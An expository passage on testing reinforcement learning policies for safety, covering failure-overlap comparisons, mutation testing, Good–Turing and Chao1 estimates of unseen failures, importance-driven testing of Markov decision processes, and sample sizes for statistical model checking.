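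Kang and colleagues also compared the starting conditions at which each method found crashes. The overlap was close to zero in all three environments. They conclude that the methods explore different regions, that any one of them misses large areas, and that testers should combine several, such as MDPFuzz and QDFuzz.

Combining methods is sensible, but near-zero overlap between the failures they find is weak evidence for it. In Bipedal Walker, 15 numbers describe a start, so two fuzzers that change these numbers at random will almost never produce exactly the same start, even if both are searching the same small region. The comparison probably required exact matches, in which case there would have been hardly any overlap however similar the crashes were.

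Another experiment in the same study suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. The researchers trained a network to recognise an approaching crash in Bipedal Walker from 25 steps of an episode, using only crashes found by one method. When they tested it on crashes found by another method, it was right at least 93% of the time. A network that never predicted a crash would have been right about 70% of the time, because 30% of the examples were crashes. But in the crash examples, those 25 steps were the last before the fall, when most falling robots probably look alike whatever first went wrong.

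A better comparison would pool the crashes from all the methods before clustering them. Suppose this gives 12 clusters, of which random testing reached 7 and MDPFuzz reached 3. If MDPFuzz's three are among the seven, it adds no new kind of failure, but if none of them are, the two methods together reach 10.

### Planting known faults

Testers can also introduce faults themselves, so that they know the total, and count how many the test suite detects. This is called mutation testing. If they produce 40 faulty agents and the suite exposes 30, it has detected 75% of the faults.

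*μPRL* (2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, using faults modelled on real ones. In experiments with several training algorithms, it distinguished strong test generators from weak ones and was much more sensitive to test set quality than an earlier tool.

The suite scored 75% on those 40 agents. A suite that easily detects badly trained agents may still miss a rare failure in a well-trained one, so the score doesn't measure what share of a well-trained agent's failures the suite has found.

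### Estimating what is still unseen

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they haven't yet seen. If many of the species they have found turned up only once, there are probably many more to discover. *STADS* (2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing ordinary software, where a "species" can be a particular path through a program.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next test will show a kind of outcome that no earlier test has shown. With n tests, it is

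number of kinds seen exactly once / n

If 500 independent tests contain five kinds of outcome that appeared only once, the estimate is 5/500, or 1%.

To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 500 tests and looking at the last one. It shows something new only if its kind doesn't appear among the other 499. This is true of five tests, so the last one is new with probability 5/500. A 501st test drawn in the same way should have almost the same chance of being new.

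In terms of the true probabilities, if kind i appears with probability pᵢ in each test, the chance that the next test shows an unseen kind is on average the sum over all kinds of

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

which is the probability that kind i appears next, multiplied by the probability that it hasn't appeared yet. The tester doesn't know any of the pᵢ and doesn't need to, because the number of kinds seen once is enough.

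The five kinds may include harmless ones, such as an unusual but successful way to park. To estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, the tester counts only the failures among them. If two of the five are failures, the estimate is 2/500, or 0.4%. With such small counts, the true value could easily be twice as high.

A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the total number of kinds. It adds

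(number of kinds seen once)² / (2 × number of kinds seen twice)

to the number of kinds seen so far. Suppose another suite has shown 12 kinds of failure, five of them once and three of them twice. The estimated total is 12 + 25/6, or about 16, so the suite has reached about three quarters of the kinds. This is probably too optimistic, because Chao1 estimates only a lower limit for the total.

Both estimates depend on how the tester defines a kind of failure. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the start or the path differs, so nearly every crash is the only one of its kind. In CARLA, random testing found 157 such crashes in 2,377 tests on average. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 157/2,377, or 6.6%, which is the same as the failure ratio. If we instead treat each of the roughly six groups of paths as a kind, each kind contains about 25 crashes on average, so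 few if any would have appeared only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. The tester should therefore choose a definition that separates failures with different causes, and do so before looking at the results.

### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

The shuffling argument works only if any of the tests could equally well have come last. This is true of random testing but not of a fuzzer, which chooses its later tests based on what the earlier ones found. *STADS* states that most of its methods assume the probability of each kind doesn't change much during the campaign.

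Suppose a tester runs 100 random parking tests and sees five kinds of outcome once each. The estimated chance that the next random test produces an unseen kind is 5/100, or 5%. A fuzzer then runs 400 more tests, all of which repeat a crash already seen several times beside the same pillar. The five rare kinds have still appeared only once each, so the estimate falls to 5/500, or 1%. But the chance for a new random test is still about 5%, because the fuzzer's tests gave no information about the rest of the car park. The chance for the fuzzer's next test may be close to zero, or much higher if the fuzzer has just reached a new area. The 1% is an average over two different ways of testing and may not be accurate for either.

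A campaign can therefore look nearly complete because the fuzzer is stuck. In 2018, *STADS* listed the size of this bias and how to correct it as open questions. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also called for methods that work when the usual assumptions don't hold.

A simple precaution is to calculate the estimate only from random tests run alongside the fuzzer. The result then applies to further random tests from the same ranges. In computer security, the estimate gives the probability that an attacker finds a weakness the tester missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* similarly limits this use to cases where the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

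## Can testing some states settle the safety of the rest?

Passing a test normally doesn't prove that a policy is safe in untested situations, but it can if the tester has a complete model of the environment. For example, if a ramp in a car park leads only to one junction, and the policy handles that junction well, the tester doesn't need to test the ramp.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, built a method on this idea, which they call importance-driven testing. The tester needs three things:

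- a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities;
- a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in the same state;
- a safety objective, such as "hit nothing", with the lowest acceptable probability δ of meeting it.

The tester can then query the policy for its action in a given state. A query takes one evaluation of the neural network, while a test execution may take hundreds.

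### The best case and the worst case

Before the first query, the policy could be any policy at all. The method therefore calculates two safety probabilities for each state s over the next n steps:

- the optimistic estimate e_opt(s, n) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve from s;
- the pessimistic estimate e_pes(s, n) is the lowest.

The real policy's safety probability must lie between them. The calculation works backwards from the end. With no steps left, both estimates are 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. With n steps left, the optimistic value of an action a is the sum over all next states s′ of

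P(s, a, s′) × e_opt(s′, n − 1)

This value is written e_opt(s, a, n). The optimistic estimate for s is the value of its best action. The pessimistic estimate comes from the same calculation with the worst action at every step.

The *rank* of a state measures how much the decision there matters:

rank(s, n) = the largest difference e_opt(s, a, n) − e_opt(s, a′, n) between any two actions a and a′

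The rank of a state s compares the best and worst actions in s, assuming every later decision is as good as possible. The boundary states in the Mario tests would usually have a high rank, while a state where every action is equally safe has a rank of 0.

The method repeats these steps:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate is at least δ, and as a failure state if its optimistic estimate is below δ.
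3. Stop if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen amount ε in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Rank the states and query the policy in the m highest.
5. In those states, delete every action that the policy did not choose from the model, then return to step 1.

(The paper's explanation of step 2 also counts a state as unsafe if its optimistic estimate equals δ. That must be a slip, because with δ = 1 it would condemn perfectly safe states. The paper's pseudocode has the rule given here.)

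### One query, three states

Suppose a parking car must stay safe with probability at least 0.9. At a junction, braking is safe with probability 0.99 and driving on with probability 0.6. On the ramp before it, both coasting and accelerating lead to the junction. On the upper floor, the car can take either the ramp or another exit that is always safe.

| State | Before any query | If the policy brakes at the junction | If it drives on |
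|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.6 to 0.99, rank 0.39 | 0.99, safe | 0.6, failure state |
| Ramp | 0.6 to 0.99, rank 0 | 0.99, safe | 0.6, failure state |
| Upper floor | 0.6 to 1, rank 0.01 | 0.99 to 1, safe | 0.6 to 1, undecided, rank 0.4 |

The junction has the highest rank, so the method queries the policy there first. If the answer is "brake", that one query settles whether all three states are safe. We still don't know which exit the policy takes from the upper floor, but both exits are safe enough.

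If the answer is "drive on", the junction and the ramp are failure states. This makes the choice of exit on the upper floor important, so its rank rises from 0.01 to 0.4 and the next query goes there. The known unsafe region grows outwards from a hazard in this way until it reaches states where the policy avoids the danger.

The ramp counts as a failure state even though the policy does nothing wrong there. Fixing the one bad decision at the junction would make both the junction and the ramp safe, so the number of failure states is not the number of bad decisions.

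### Why the estimates meet

Every query removes actions from the model. With fewer options, the best can't get better and the worst can't get worse, so the optimistic estimate never rises and the pessimistic one never falls. If the tester queried every state, only the policy's own actions would remain, and both estimates would equal the policy's true safety probability in the model. The procedure therefore ends after at most one query per state.

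Testing can end much sooner, because states with a rank of 0 need no query. If all the remaining states have rank 0, every policy that fits the answers so far is equally safe, and the estimates already agree. But small ranks still matter because they add up. Two hundred decisions with a rank of 0.001 each can leave a gap of 0.2 between the estimates. The stopping rule is therefore based on the gap rather than the ranks.

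The pessimistic estimate assumes that the policy takes the most dangerous action in every state where it hasn't been tested, so the real policy can't do worse. If the estimate is still at least 0.9, this proves that the policy meets the 0.9 objective in the model, without the need for a confidence level. Coverage measures offer no such guarantee about the states they leave out.

A tester who stops at a gap of 0.05 may have to leave some states undecided. If the estimates for a state are 0.88 and 0.92, the policy could be on either side of a threshold of 0.9.

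Pranger and colleagues call their choice of test cases optimal, meaning that the method always queries the states where a decision matters most for safety. That doesn't guarantee the fewest queries. Querying a state with a rank of 0.3 that half the routes pass through may settle the safety of more states than querying a dead end with a rank of 0.39, but the method queries the dead end first.

### Lava, drones and one-way streets

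Pranger and colleagues first used a gridworld with 196 states, one for each combination of 49 squares and four directions the agent can face. Slippery tiles surrounded a patch of lava. When the agent tried to move forward on a slippery tile, it succeeded only a third of the time and otherwise slid to the side or diagonally. The objective was to avoid the lava with certainty.

The experiment covered two policies. The first had always started its training episodes in the same state, and the method needed to query 33 states, or 17% of the total, to classify the whole gridworld. It found 145 safe states and 51 failure states. The failure states include any from which no policy could be certain of avoiding the lava. The second policy had trained from random starting states, and the method needed only one round of queries to prove it safe in every state where safety was possible.

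For comparison, the researchers ran the same method with the states queried in random order, and it needed almost all 196. We would expect this if a few states are decisive, because if 33 particular states all need a query, a random order reaches the last of them after about 191 queries on average. Ordinary random tests of ten steps each revealed only a few failing states and proved nothing about the others.

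A larger experiment used a drone that had to reach its goal in the wind without hitting a building or leaving the area. The model had 25,517 states, and the required safety probability was 0.95. Badings and colleagues had computed the policies, one for each wind level, using a method designed to make them safe.

| Wind level | Failure states where a better policy could have been safe | Time with ranking (seconds) | Time in random order (seconds) |
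|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 269 | 1,793 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 | 2,227 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 | 2,570 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 | 2,844 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 | 4,016 |

Ranking made the analysis almost seven times as fast in light wind but less than twice as fast in the strongest wind. The paper breaks down the time for only one case, in which queries took only about 0.02 seconds of the total. Here, ranking mainly saves repeated calculation on the model.

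A count of failed tests can also be misleading, as in the drone example. At wind level 0.75, random testing with 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test produced 613 failures on average, but the policy fell short of what was possible in only 15 states. If the tests started in states drawn evenly from the model, only about 10 to 30 tests would have started in those 15 states. Most of the failures probably came from states where no policy could reach 0.95, or where the policy did reach it but the test failed by chance.

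The same method can check performance instead of safety. In a 426-state model of part of Barcelona, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The method found wrong decisions at several crossings in one policy and proved another optimal from every state. Ranking cut the time from 37 to 25 seconds for the faulty policy but made no difference for the optimal one.

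### Testing part of a cluster

The model of the Atari game Skiing, where the player must avoid trees and poles, is harder to deal with because it has about 2.2 million states, each a combination of position, tilt and speed. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters and ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each. They marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any of its tests failed, and as safe otherwise.

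With clusters of 25 states on average, testing only some states in each cluster reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, about the reduction expected from testing one state in five. The analysis took about 86 minutes instead of 127. Larger clusters saved less because a single failure in one makes the method treat many states that may be safe as unsafe, and it then has to do more testing around the enlarged unsafe region.

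Clustering removes the guarantee, because the policy may act differently in two states that look alike. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester picks five, the chance of missing it is 80%. With three unsafe states, the chance of missing all of them is still about 50%. Missing an unsafe state can also make other states look safe, because the model then treats the whole cluster as a safe place to end up. If the junction in the earlier example were in a cluster wrongly marked safe, the ramp would count as safe too. The Skiing policy seemed to avoid every collision unless it started too close to an obstacle, but a test that uses clustering can't prove this.

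In principle, a tester could replace this guess with a proof of what the network does across a group of similar inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification. For example, a tester might prove that a robot never chooses to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. The proof doesn't require a model of the environment, but it covers only the choice of action, not what follows from it. In the worst case, the computation required by exact methods also grows exponentially with the size of the network. Importance-driven testing, by contrast, can treat a network of any size as a black box, but it has to calculate estimates for every state in the model.

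### A proof about the model

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities. If braking at the junction is assumed to be safe with probability 0.99 but the true probability is 0.85, the method will certify a policy that misses the 0.9 objective, and further queries won't reveal the error.

Small errors can also build up over an episode. If the model assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong states at each step, its estimate of the probability of staying safe for 200 steps can be wrong by up to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percentage points.

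Few real environments come with a model, so Pranger and colleagues suggest learning one while the policy trains. Researchers already do this for *shields*, programs that block an agent's action when a model predicts too much danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modeling an opponent that moved at random took more data than modeling obstacles that stay still. The robust version of one estimator, which uses the worst case consistent with the data, sometimes never became precise enough to use.

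The model must also be finite, which means dividing a real car's position and speed into discrete steps. Building such a model is infeasible for a task as large as CARLA, as is trying every starting state. Each state has to contain everything that affects the policy's choice. If two situations share one state in the model but look different on the policy's camera, querying the policy in one doesn't show what it would choose in the other.

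Finally, the method doesn't cover policies that choose actions at random, though Pranger and colleagues plan to include them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) handles such policies with Storm, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a model. Policies with a memory of earlier observations are even harder to verify, because a proof would have to consider every internal state the network can reach. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples these internal states while the policy acts and bounds the error statistically.

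### Counting executions instead of states

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of failure without classifying states. The tester fixes a starting distribution, runs the policy k times and calculates the ordinary failure ratio. The method adds a way to choose k so that the ratio is within a stated error ε of the true failure probability, with a stated confidence.

The usual choice of k comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the ratio is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²), whatever the true failure probability. If this chance may be at most α, then

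k ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the result is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 executions.

| Error allowed | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | about 1.84 million | about 2.65 million |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra executions, but making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many executions. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,445 executions are enough for either a gridworld or CARLA.

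PRISM, a widely used model checker, includes a method based on this bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call the bound sound but inefficient. A method is sound if its 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the failure probability. They show that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is also sound. In the worst case, where the policy fails half the time, it needs only about 9,700 executions for an error of 0.01. Its advantage over Hoeffding's inequality is much greater when failures are rare.

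The Wilson interval is not sound in this sense, because a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time only on average over all failure probabilities. For a policy that fails 17 times in 100,000, a 95% Wilson interval from 1,000 tests misses the true value about 16% of the time. The Wilson interval is reasonable for summarising an experiment but a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Budde and colleagues also warn against recalculating an interval after every execution and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough, because even the Clopper–Pearson interval then loses its guarantee.

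### Does statistical model checking need a model?

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) applied the method to neural networks. The network chooses the actions in a Markov decision process, and the tester samples the resulting episodes. The paper tested policies on Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The researchers repeated the analysis from every square of the track to find where a policy was weak. On one track, 20,000 more training episodes slightly raised the average return but left an area near the start from which the car reached the goal less than a quarter of the time.

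That version needs a formal model that a computer can execute, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues removed this requirement in *PyDSMC* (2025). Their program works with any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, and the tester can define what to measure. In one gridworld with moving obstacles, their agent reached its goal in only 49% of episodes but had an estimated collision probability of 0. It often stood still until time ran out. A single failure ratio for "did not reach the goal" would not have distinguished these timeouts from collisions.

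PyDSMC offers sound intervals, but by default it uses the normal approximation for probabilities. If no failure has occurred, the resulting interval has zero width, which would wrongly rule out any risk. The sound setting is therefore the better choice for safety testing.

*RECREG* (2026), another shielding method, estimates the transition probabilities from data and then either calculates the risk exactly or samples episodes from the learned model. For a total error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, its formula requires 73,778 sampled episodes. This is four times Hoeffding's number because the formula reserves half of the permitted error for mistakes in the model.

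### One starting distribution or every state

Statistical model checking estimates the policy's overall risk from the chosen starting states. If the drone almost never enters a certain alley, a fault there hardly affects the estimate, and the tester may not find it. The tester could instead check each of the drone's 25,517 states separately. By Hoeffding's formula, 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value would take about 69,000 executions per state, or almost 1.8 billion in total. Importance-driven testing needs at most 25,517 queries, provided the model is right.

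Once the method's estimates have met, it also gives the failure probability for any starting distribution without another query, because only the share of episodes that start in each state changes. But the stopping rule limits the precision. Pranger and colleagues allowed a gap of 0.05, so the failure probability could be uncertain by almost 5 percentage points, which is too much for a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes.
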